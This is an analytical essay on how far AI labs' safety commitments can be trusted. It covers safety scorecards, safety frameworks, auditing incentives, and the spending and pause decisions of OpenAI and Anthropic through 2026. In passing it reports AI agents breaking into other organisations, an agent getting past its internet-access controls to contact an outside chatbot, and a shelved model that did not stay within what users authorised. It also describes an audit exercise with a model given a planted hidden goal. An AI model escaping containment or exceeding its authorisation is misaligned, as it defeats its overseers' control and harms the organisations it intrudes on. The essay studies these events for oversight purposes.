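Labs have a reasonable excuse for some of their silence, because a detailed account of their defences could help a thief. But Wang and colleagues point out that at least one company publicly met each of the three requirements on weights, so others could probably reveal more than they do.

Neglect is a more convincing explanation for the low scores on rewards for reporting flaws, which averaged 34 per cent, with eight companies scoring zero. A reward can't encourage outsiders to report flaws if they don't know about it, so a company that keeps it secret has in effect not kept the promise.

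Companies also scored better on visible work than on hidden work. Twelve of the 16 earned the point for advancing safety research, but only Google and Inflection earned the one for empowering their trust and safety teams. To earn that point, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. OpenAI and Anthropic missed it, though they may have had such teams without describing them in enough detail.

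High scores can also be misleading. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but half of the companies received full marks even though they made no models that produce either.

### Rating safety frameworks

A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, rated 12 frameworks for the organisation SaferAI. They used 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider", and they gave the quotation and reasoning behind each score.

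Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 33, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best existing framework on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The gap was widest in governance, where banks and nuclear plants offer models to follow. Seven of the 12 frameworks did not mention internal audit, and only Anthropic's described in any detail a senior officer responsible for carrying out the policy.

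The measures closest to alignment were the weakest of those for reducing known risks. The median score for safeguards against a model escaping human control was 6 per cent. Anthropic promised to develop an "affirmative case" that its models were safe but did not explain how. Google DeepMind wrote that it was researching approaches, and OpenAI described how it wanted models to behave without giving measurable limits. The labs may not know what will work. Even so, a lab could cut its alignment spending sharply without breaking any commitment in these documents.

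The ratings cover only what companies wrote in their frameworks, not whether they followed them. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the report on test results that its framework had promised. SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that SaferAI rated.

### Report cards and public language

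The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). For the index, seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies in six areas, including current harms, governance and plans for preventing catastrophe, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. They relied on public information and what the companies told them.

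Anthropic received a C+ (2.66 points) and OpenAI a C (2.28), according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). No company earned an A in any area, and the reviewers judged all nine companies' efforts to prevent catastrophe entirely inadequate. The French company Mistral, which came last, objected that the index does not suit developers who let users download and modify their models.

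The table sets the index beside the two earlier scorecards.

| Company | White House promises, to end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | Safety index, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 77% | 20% | C |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded |
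| xAI | Not scored | 16% | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead on all three scorecards, but these draw on many of the same documents, and a company with more staff to write them will tend to do well each time. Lower down, the order depends on what the graders count. Meta's framework scored slightly above Google DeepMind's on one scorecard because Meta's wording was firmer. Another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent.

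The index published on 7 July ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, praising its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. Two weeks later OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and on 30 July Anthropic, which ranked first overall, disclosed the break-ins by its own models. The index's reviewers could see that OpenAI ran many tests, but they had little way to tell whether it could contain the models it was testing. The incidents don't prove the grades wrong, because companies with lower grades may have had similar failures and not reported them.

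The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from a Stanford-led group, scores companies only on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, risks and use. The average score in the 2025 edition was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, though some of the questions had changed. IBM scored 95, xAI scored 14, and the leading labs landed in the middle. The researchers suggested that these labs want to avoid the embarrassment of a low score but have little reason to lead. If so, concern for reputation leads a lab to do about as much as its rivals but no more.

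In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) searched 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025. They found a form of the word "ethics" in only 16, usually in passing. In 2024 the articles used "safe" and related words 687 times, "alignment" 40 times and "ethics" seven times. Of 52 research articles that OpenAI labelled "Ethics & Safety", seven used the word "ethics" in the text.

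Wilfley and colleagues connect this to ethics-washing, in which companies use ethical language to protect their reputations without accepting any constraint. The numbers fit a company that prefers to talk about safety, but they are weak evidence about its conduct, because an article can deal with discrimination without using the word "ethics" and the yearly totals also rise when a company publishes more. They also don't measure spending. Mentions of "alignment" peaked at 57 in 2022, years before OpenAI's agents needed monitoring on today's scale.

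### Why scores from public documents reward disclosure

Suppose a scorecard credits only practices for which a lab has published evidence. A lab that carries out 90 per cent of the practices and publishes evidence for half of them scores 45 per cent. A second lab that carries out 60 per cent and publishes evidence for nine-tenths of them scores 54 per cent and ranks higher. The first lab could gain nine points by documenting a further tenth of what it already does, but only five by adopting all the remaining practices and disclosing them at its usual rate. Documenting existing practices also usually costs less than adopting new ones, so the scorecard, too, rewards visible work.

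The grades for companies that stay silent are especially hard to interpret. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the Future of Life Institute's survey, and three of the four received an F. Careless companies may be less willing to answer, but a company that doesn't answer also gives reviewers less to credit.

Rewarding disclosure still helps, because employees and journalists can check a specific claim. xAI's missing report was embarrassing only because the company had promised one in its framework. A scorecard can therefore raise the chance that outsiders detect neglect, even if the score is a poor measure of safety. However, companies may respond by making promises that outsiders can't check.

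### How frameworks spread from lab to lab

Anthropic published the first such framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed within months and Google DeepMind in 2024, which is consistent with a race to the top. But governments were also encouraging these frameworks. In October 2023 the British government published guidance that recommended policies of this kind, and in May 2024 companies at an international summit in Seoul promised to publish frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that 12 companies had published one and six others had promised to but had not.

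The spread of these frameworks is good evidence that labs will copy a document, but there is less evidence that they copy its stronger provisions. Anthropic's framework created a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves decisions and oversees the policy, but no other company scored above 25 per cent for having such a post. Promises to protect staff who report problems should matter to recruits, so if competition for researchers drove the copying, these promises should have spread quickly. Yet Anthropic scored 90 per cent on this measure, while OpenAI, its closest rival for staff, scored 25. OpenAI may offer protections in other documents that the ratings don't cover.

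On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best answer came from a company other than Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, so those five could have learned from others. Stelling and colleagues suggest a less flattering explanation for the other companies' high scores, that companies under less scrutiny can more easily publish ambitious promises because nobody presses them to follow through.

Some companies weakened their safety frameworks. In a February 2025 draft, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards. In the final version, published in August, it said only that it might give outsiders more information, and it dropped specific limits on dangerous capabilities. Grok 4, released between the two, had exceeded the draft's limits in tests of hacking ability. In the third version of its framework, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold tied to doubling the pace of AI research with the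 vaguer "substantially accelerating", and allowed itself to weigh the added risk of a release against what competitors were already doing. The companies may have kept stronger practices in private, but neither explained the changes.

The reviewers of the July 2026 index concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The institute fears that such changes push other companies to lower their standards too, according to a South Korean newspaper report, *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026).

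Some frameworks tie a lab's duties to its rivals' behaviour. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that SaferAI rated, the company might lower its safeguards if a competitor lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own contribution to the danger would then be small. Meta's threshold applied only if its model would "uniquely" make a catastrophe possible.

If two labs each allow themselves 10 per cent more risk than the other currently poses, and take turns using the full allowance, the risk after ten turns is about 2.6 times what it was, although neither lab has broken its policy. The same clauses would tighten standards if rivals became safer. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, defends some flexibility, arguing that fixed limits penalise a careful lab when others go ahead anyway.

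### What auditors with inside access could add

An auditor can tell a careful lab that publishes little from a careless one that publishes a lot, if the lab lets the auditor see enough. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), by Miles Brundage and many co-authors, defines an audit as an outside check of a developer's claims and practices against relevant standards, using secure access to non-public information. It describes four levels of assurance, from a lowest level that audits particular systems over a limited period to a highest level of continuous checking designed to work even if the lab tries to deceive the auditor.

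The experiment by Marks and colleagues shows how much access can matter. Four teams searched the model for a hidden goal that Anthropic had planted, without knowing what it was. The three teams that succeeded could study the model's weights and training data. The fourth could only send the model requests, as a customer would, and it failed. Four teams are a very small sample, and a real auditor, unlike these teams, wouldn't know whether there was anything to find. But if skilled researchers couldn't find a planted flaw from the outside, customers are unlikely to find an accidental one.

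Few frameworks promised anything like this. G42 promised annual outside audits of whether it followed its policy. Anthropic promised a review of procedure only, about once a year, so the reviewer would check whether the company had carried out an assessment but not whether the assessment was any good. Such a review is similar to verifiability in the credence-goods experiment, which had little effect by itself. None of the 12 companies promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

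In September 2026 Anthropic promised to admit evaluators to work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. They could see things that no scorecard covers, such as whether anyone acts on a monitor's warnings or how often a launch goes ahead over the safety team's objections. They would also see problems before release, while the company could still fix them.

How much this strengthens a lab's incentives depends on who sees the results. Suppose evaluators have a 40 per cent chance of finding neglect in any year. Under the repeat-sale condition from earlier, with a rent of 100 and a discount factor of 0.9, reputation can sustain safety spending of about 78 if the evaluators publish everything they find. That figure falls to about 47 if the lab can suppress three-quarters of the findings, and to about 15 if it can suppress 95 per cent. Evaluators who report only to managers could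 still help a lab that wants to improve, as private results helped Pennsylvania's surgeons.

Evaluators with access inside a lab still don't see all of its work. If they check a fixed list of practices, the lab has reason to move staff from unlisted work to listed work. This is less of a problem when evaluators can choose their own questions, but buyers then find it harder to judge whether one lab's evaluators are stricter than another's.

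### Laws that enforce a lab's own promises

Governments have started to give frameworks legal force. Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer of the most powerful models can show that it complies by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. California's SB-53 law requires large developers to publish frameworks, including their policy on models they use internally, and sets fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework.

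A fine of $1 million is small for these companies. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in that much about every eight minutes. The law could matter more by publicly establishing that a lab broke its word, which would also harm the lab's reputation. But someone has to discover the violation first, and outsiders can't see most of the work a framework covers.

Such a law may also encourage vague promises. A lab that promises outside testing before every release risks a fine if it skips a test, but it can avoid that risk by writing only that it "may invite outsiders" to test its safeguards. Stelling and colleagues note that detailed promises can expose a company to liability, and that it is still legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. Minimum requirements for every lab would reduce this problem, because a lab couldn't avoid them by making vaguer promises.

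### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Audits could also fail because labs hire their own auditors. Delaney and colleagues warn that labs may prefer evaluators whose tests are easier to pass, and compare this with lax auditing of company accounts. A strict auditor charges more and may embarrass its client. If a lab's customers can't tell strict auditors from lenient ones, even a careful lab gains little by paying for a strict one, and lenient auditors win most of the business.

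*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows that government payments can make things worse if they reward the wrong result. The paper models a market in which AI companies must buy the services of private regulators, and both gradually adopt whatever has worked best. If the government pays regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, companies learn which regulators are thorough, and they behave safely when one of those is checking. The thorough regulators then catch nobody, get no government payments and stop investing in better methods.

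Suppose, with invented numbers, that a thorough check costs the regulator 3 and a catch earns it 10. If half of the companies cut corners, the regulator earns an average of 5 per check, a profit of 2. Once companies adapt and only one in ten cuts corners, it earns 1 and loses 2, even though its checks are the reason the companies are behaving.

Bova and colleagues recommend paying regulators unless they miss unsafe behaviour they should have caught. Suppose the payment is 5 and a thorough regulator keeps 2 after its costs. A regulator that does no checking keeps all 5 unless a lapse it missed comes to light, so it earns less on average than the thorough one only if the chance of that is above 60 per cent. A penalty of 20 on top of the lost payment lowers that threshold to 12 per cent. The scheme therefore works well for failures that customers will eventually notice, but much less well for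 weaknesses that may stay hidden for years.

A field experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests another remedy. Factories there had to have their emissions audited, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports that auditors routinely recorded emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

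Regulators could assign and pay AI auditors in the same way. Repeating the measurements would be harder than it is for chimneys, because there is no agreed instrument for measuring a model's alignment. In place of some repeat measurements, a regulator could give auditors a model with a hidden goal, as Anthropic did with its four teams, and stop using those who usually fail to find it. This would test an auditor's skill, but not whether it would report a real flaw at a lab whose business it wanted to keep.

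## Spending promises and costly decisions since 2023

Until independent auditors can inspect the labs, the most direct evidence of what a lab will give up for safety is what it has already given up. OpenAI and Anthropic have each made an ambitious promise and later weakened or withdrawn it, and in 2026 each held back models or training. Each decision can be judged by what the lab gave up, whether outsiders could check it, whether it came before or after a public embarrassment, and whether it lasted. Expensive work that a lab starts before anyone complains, and is still doing a year later, is better evidence of commitment than a promise made the week after an accident.

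### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment under Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team had four years to find a way of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured to date, spread over the four years. No accident had prompted the promise, but governments were watching closely. Later that month, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from OpenAI and other companies.

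The phrase "secured to date" made the promise smaller than it sounded, because OpenAI's computing power was growing fast. For example, a lab that has secured 100 units, uses 100 in the first year and triples its use every year after that will use 4,000 units in four years, and the promised 20 units will be half of 1 per cent of the total. The promise would still be generous if the team got its 20 units in the first year, when they would be a fifth of the computing power used. OpenAI published neither the amount it had secured nor a timetable, so no outsider could calculate what the team was due.

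In December 2023 the team published a study of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and OpenAI and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, offered $10 million in grants to outside researchers. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI moved the team's members into its other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that its research was getting harder to do.

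A few days later Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never received anything close to 20 per cent. His half-dozen sources said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. Nobody had told the team whether the 20 per cent would be spread evenly over the four years or come mostly in the fourth. If most of it was due in the fourth year, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 without breaking its promise, since more than three years remained.

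Kahn's sources were anonymous, and Leike soon joined a competitor. In *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, Landymore observes that public resignations over safety often also advertise the person leaving or their next company. But the accounts from Kahn's sources and Leike agree, and OpenAI could have answered them by publishing how much computing power the team had used.

OpenAI instead reinterpreted the promise. After five American senators asked in July 2024 whether the company would honour it, OpenAI replied that the 20 per cent had always covered safety work across the whole company. Altman then repeated in public that OpenAI would give at least 20 per cent of its computing resources to such work. Safety work includes filters against misuse and tests before a launch, so it is much broader than the team's research. Altman also left out "secured to date". In the example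 above, a fifth of all the computing power used over four years would be 800 units, 40 times the original promise. OpenAI has not published a figure that would show which version, if either, it is keeping.

Insiders disagreed about how serious OpenAI was about alignment. John Schulman, a co-founder who took charge of alignment research after Leike, also left for Anthropic in August 2024. He said that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and that he wasn't leaving for lack of support, since OpenAI's leaders had supported the work. Investors did not appear to mind. They valued OpenAI at $157 billion that October, up from about $86 billion early in the year. The episode hurt the company mainly through the loss of researchers, and the public learned of it only because some of them talked.

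A second closure, in February 2026, is much weaker evidence about alignment spending. The newsletter Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team, and OpenAI confirmed this to TechCrunch, calling it a routine reorganisation. The team's roughly six members moved to other jobs, and its leader, Josh Achiam, became the company's chief futurist. Despite its name, the team mainly helped staff and the public understand OpenAI's mission and did not train or monitor models, so closing it saved little money and removed little protection.

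### Anthropic's pledge to pause

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a safety framework in which it promised to stop training more capable models whenever its safety measures could not keep up. The promise cost nothing at the time and would become expensive only if the company's models grew dangerous faster than its safeguards improved.

The policy did lead to some spending. In May 2025 Anthropic launched its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model would help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. But those protections guard against misuse by people rather than misbehaviour by the model. Anthropic never announced a training pause under the pledge.

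Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 without the pledge. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for its safeguards, and regular Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and how it is handling them.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Billy Perrigo of TIME that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training while its competitors raced ahead. The company gave further reasons when it announced the change. Tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had not passed the rules that Anthropic had hoped its example would encourage. And one company probably could not meet the policy's strictest security requirements alone.

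Critics reply that the new condition may almost never hold. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months is not a significant lead, Anthropic will hardly ever have to stop, and if every lab adopted the same rule, none would have to stop. Chris Painter of METR told TIME that the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk are falling behind the models. He also worried that, without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no single moment that triggers alarm. Other critics object that a company can publish an excellent report on a risk and then continue anyway.

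A lab that expects to abandon a pledge when it falls due misleads everyone who relies on it, including rivals deciding how careful to be. Anthropic can fairly say in partial defence that it changed its published policy openly, so anyone could compare the old and new wording on the day the change took effect. Outsiders had no such warning about OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge. But they could check only the wording of Anthropic's policy, not how close the company had come to the point at which it would have had to stop.

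The policy may also have less legal force than it appears to. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB-53, and he takes this as evidence that a lab can submit one document to satisfy the law and operate under another. If the state's fines apply only to the compliance document, Anthropic can change its main policy without risking a fine.

In a smaller reversal, customers pushed against a safety measure. Anthropic decided to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which it stores none of a business customer's data, and then reversed the decision. Shaya Zarkesh (2026), a researcher who left Anthropic that summer, criticizes the company in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* and lists this policy and the pause pledge as two safety policies that gave way to competition.

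Stored records help a lab investigate misuse or misbehaviour, but confidential material in them could leak. Mowshowitz counted Anthropic's data terms among the reasons its sales growth slowed that summer. Customers could easily see the loss of privacy, while the benefit was hidden and went partly to other people. In such a case, a lab that protects its reputation with customers will do less for safety.

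### Pauses and a shelved model in 2026

Both companies stopped some training in the summer of 2026 after their agents had broken into other organisations. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused, for two weeks, some of the reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release. In this stage of training, developers reward a model for completing tasks. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), it also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August.

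OpenAI stopped again in September, after an agent in a training run got past the controls on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The company ended that run and suspended other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. In an essay on 30 November, Altman and Brockman said that this pause came at a "real competitive cost" but gave no figure, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They also said that OpenAI makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. By then the company had resumed training frontier models, but without live internet access.

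In late September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what its users had authorised. OpenAI takes in $50 billion a year, or nearly $1 billion a week, so if the new model had raised sales by 5 per cent, each week of delay cost about $48 million in sales. The true figure could be much higher or lower, and some customers will have kept paying for the older model. OpenAI continued the line of models, and a chart it published in November included GPT-6.2 and a newer internal model.

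Anthropic took similar steps. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after the two incidents it had disclosed in late July. Anthropic said the pause covered its higher-risk training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, and that it also halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. They made up just under 3 per cent of the 5,300 people it employed when it listed its shares.

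All these decisions followed accidents that were already public or soon would be. Outsiders could see that GPT-6.1 Astra was not on sale, but they could not observe the training pauses and had only each company's word for how much work had stopped. The pauses were also meant to be temporary. Whether they achieved anything depends on the safeguards the labs added before resuming training, which outsiders could not inspect either.

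### Which of these decisions were alignment spending

The clearest case is OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which gave up sales rather than release a model that did not behave as intended. But OpenAI also had an ordinary commercial reason to wait, because customers soon notice an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

The training pauses count partly as alignment spending. When a lab stops training because its agents keep escaping, the delay counts if the lab uses it to improve monitoring and find out why they escape. It is less clear whether time spent strengthening containment counts, because the agents themselves behave no better. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said how it divided the time between the two.

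Most of the 150 product engineers' work falls outside the definition. Reliability work usually keeps the service running, and privacy work protects customers' documents. Some security work protects a model's weights from theft and some contains the model itself, but only the second kind bears on alignment. Calling the whole transfer a safety investment would be accurate in a broad sense but would overstate what Anthropic added to alignment. Much of the transfer went towards things that business customers can check.

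The later transfer that Amodei described in November is closer to alignment spending. Anthropic moved staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models for users) to security, alignment and monitoring, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. Those people had been making models more capable or serving customers, so Anthropic gave up some of that work by moving them. It did not say how many of the 100 or more people went to alignment, so outsiders cannot tell whether most of them went there or to security.

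### OpenAI publishes its pretraining loss

By November both companies were proposing rules for the whole industry, and OpenAI supported its proposal with figures that labs normally keep secret. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives the company's internal measure of pretraining progress from GPT-3.5 onwards. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* confirms the publication and Altman's support for the proposal.

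The measure works as follows. During pretraining, a model reads text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂, and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its loss is:

L = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) / N

A model that predicted everything perfectly would have a loss of zero. Pachocki gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. If he uses natural logarithms, as is usual, these models gave the correct token a typical probability of about 37, 40 and 47 per cent. He expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, which would correspond to a typical probability of about 50 per cent. Small improvements in prediction have accompanied large changes in what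 models can do, and Pachocki says nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss.

He proposes that developers agree on a limit, based on this measure and others, and not cross it until they have a specific way to understand and monitor their models, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. He thinks that AI could bring a rush of discoveries about pretraining as early as 2027 and that progress on alignment and monitoring is unlikely to keep up.

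Pachocki says that publishing internal pretraining metrics gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* found no comparable figures from other labs. Zarkesh calls such numbers some of the most closely guarded information in the industry and describes the release as "a true olive branch". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had refused to sign its non-criticism agreement, thanked the company and said that Anthropic had shared less. His thanks carry some weight because he has been one of OpenAI's harshest critics.

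Outsiders can't confirm the figures, however, because OpenAI measured the loss on its own internal code, which nobody else can read. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may come from the way OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but reports that OpenAI admitted testing on little data. Pachocki himself says that labs use different texts, so their numbers are hard to compare, and that the lowest possible loss is unknown.

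The measure also misses progress made after pretraining. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models improved enormously because they learned to reason step by step. A limit based on loss alone would barely have restrained OpenAI during those years. Pachocki acknowledges this gap, so he wants to combine loss with other measurements.

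Publishing a number takes little staff time or computing power and delays nothing, so it does not count as alignment spending. It is also a poor signal of care in Spence's sense, because giving up secrecy would hurt a careless lab about as much as a careful one. But it could help make a lab's delay for safety something outsiders can check. If evaluators could measure every lab's loss on the same hidden text, they could tell when a company had trained past an agreed limit.

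Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that Altman and Brockman did not say in the November essay where the first limit should lie, who would verify it or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Without a verifier or a penalty, the agreement would depend on the labs' reputations with one another. Labs know more about each other's work than customers do, but they can't see each other's training runs.

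### Anthropic delays a training run

In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that labs must slow the improvement of their models so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In a sequel on 30 November, he proposed legislation that would let regulators block the training or release of models that fail safety requirements. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model from November to January.

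The reports of the delay accurately describe what Amodei said. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, and ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) both rely on his essay, as do the other accounts. None of them offers independent evidence that Anthropic was otherwise ready to start training in November.

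In a LessWrong discussion that StanislavKrym (2026) opened with *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one commenter asked whether the delay might be safetywashing, since Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one generation of models and be ready to spend the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Others replied that a fake pause would be so brazen that an employee would expose it, and that Anthropic would lose its credibility for a small gain. This is the repeat-sale argument again, and its strength depends on whether staff with valuable shares would speak up. The evaluators Anthropic now lets in could settle the question if they can see the training schedule and are free to publish it.

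If the delay is genuine, Anthropic gives up a lot, though more in time than in money. Six weeks would use up half of its lead over a rival three months behind. Its chips need not sit idle, because it is continuing smaller research projects and can use spare capacity to serve customers.

Amodei said the delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment. According to Business Today, Anthropic has so far fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, set up restricted computing environments, replaced outside software with its own and reviewed its training data to improve alignment. Only the training data review is plainly alignment work. The company has also postponed the general release of some models until it can detect misuse better, which is a safety measure but not an alignment measure. *Anthropic's next model slips to January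 as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) likewise describes the staff as moving to safety in general.

Anthropic is also trying out a voluntary waiting period. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to make future models more capable, although safety researchers can use it as soon as the company approves it for internal work. This is more a trial of the procedure than a serious limit on the pace of development. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models. If a lab trained such a model every three months, a 14-day wait would cover about 15 per cent of the interval, while a 90-day wait would cover nearly all of it, leaving each model little time to help build its successor.

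The delay goes beyond what Anthropic's written policy appears to require. In February the company dropped its general pledge to pause, and in November it delayed a run, though it said no incident had prompted the decision. A formal promise is therefore an unreliable guide to what a lab will do, since the lab may do less or more than it promised. But a voluntary delay is easy to end. Anthropic may extend this one if it judges its own progress by January unsatisfactory.

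### Zarkesh's complaint about trust

Both sets of proposals require labs to trust one another, and Zarkesh thinks Anthropic is badly placed to do so. He joined in October 2024, later led a team that built research infrastructure, and left about three months before publishing his letter on 26 November. He believes Anthropic's founders and staff sincerely want to do good, and he credits the company with real sacrifices, including the delayed training run and moving capability researchers to safety.

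He complains that Anthropic has a standing reason to treat its rivals' safety moves as self-interested. The company justifies building ever more powerful models partly by arguing that other companies can't be trusted to lead. The better its rivals behave, the weaker that argument becomes, so Anthropic benefits from thinking badly of them. He says the same pressure affects individuals, because staff who took a generous view of OpenAI would have to ask whether their own work had done harm. He fears that Anthropic will find reasonable-sounding objections to every proposal that would make it lose its position.

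A commenter in the LessWrong discussion gives a version of the reasoning that Zarkesh distrusts. If AI turns out well 80 per cent of the time when Anthropic develops it quickly, and 60 per cent of the time when anyone else does, then Anthropic would be wrong to stop alone. With a one-in-three chance of getting there first, staying in the race raises the overall chance of a good outcome from 60 to about 67 per cent. But if the true figure for its rivals is 75 per cent, staying adds less than 2 points, and a slightly faster race could easily cancel that. The case for racing depends heavily on Anthropic's estimate of its rivals, and Zarkesh argues that Anthropic is not a neutral judge of them.

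Zarkesh concedes that suspicion of OpenAI's proposal need not be mere bias. OpenAI may believe that a limit based on loss would suit its own competitive position, and he expects each lab's preferences about regulation to reflect its interests to some degree. He still thinks that publishing the figures was an act of good faith. If a lab dismisses every such act as strategy, other labs gain much less from acting in good faith, so Anthropic's distrust could weaken the race to the top that it says it wants.

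Zarkesh has left Anthropic and may want to justify leaving. He also infers much of what he says about motives from the company's position, and cites no particular meeting or decision in which it dismissed a rival's proposal. But his letter is more useful than a general accusation because he names habits of thought that he says he shared.

### What the decisions reveal about motive

The table compares the main cases on the four questions.

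| Decision | Cost to the lab | Could outsiders check it? | Before or after exposure? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 20 per cent for Superalignment | Undisclosed; insiders said far less than promised | No | Before | Team closed after ten months |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | None unless triggered | Only the wording | Before | Dropped after 29 months |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Several weeks of some training | No | After | Ended once safeguards changed |
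| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Sales of a new model | Yes, by its absence | After | A newer model existed by November |
| Anthropic's pause of riskier training | Several weeks of some training | No | After | Temporary |
| OpenAI's publication of its loss | Secrecy | Not independently | After the summer's incidents | Promised to continue |
| Anthropic's six-week delay | Perhaps half of a short lead | Not yet | After the summer's incidents, though none prompted it, Anthropic says | Due to end in January |

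Neither of the two promises made before any accident held, and most of the costly acts came after one. We would expect this from the repeat-sale argument, since the break-ins revealed failures the public could not otherwise have seen. But an accident also gives sincere leaders new information. Leaders who cared only about safety would also have stopped training in August 2026, because they had just learned that their containment did not work.

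Fear of regulation would lead to much the same behaviour. A lab that expects strict laws might slow down to show that it can regulate itself, or help write rules that its rivals would find harder to follow. Another commenter on LessWrong noted with suspicion that Anthropic's delay is due to end about when a new Congress is seated, and Lotz reports growing calls in Washington for restrictions on AI. Amodei's proposals would bind Anthropic too, and he opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further, which counts against the simplest version of the suspicion. But a company that has already slowed down would benefit from a law that makes its competitors do the same.

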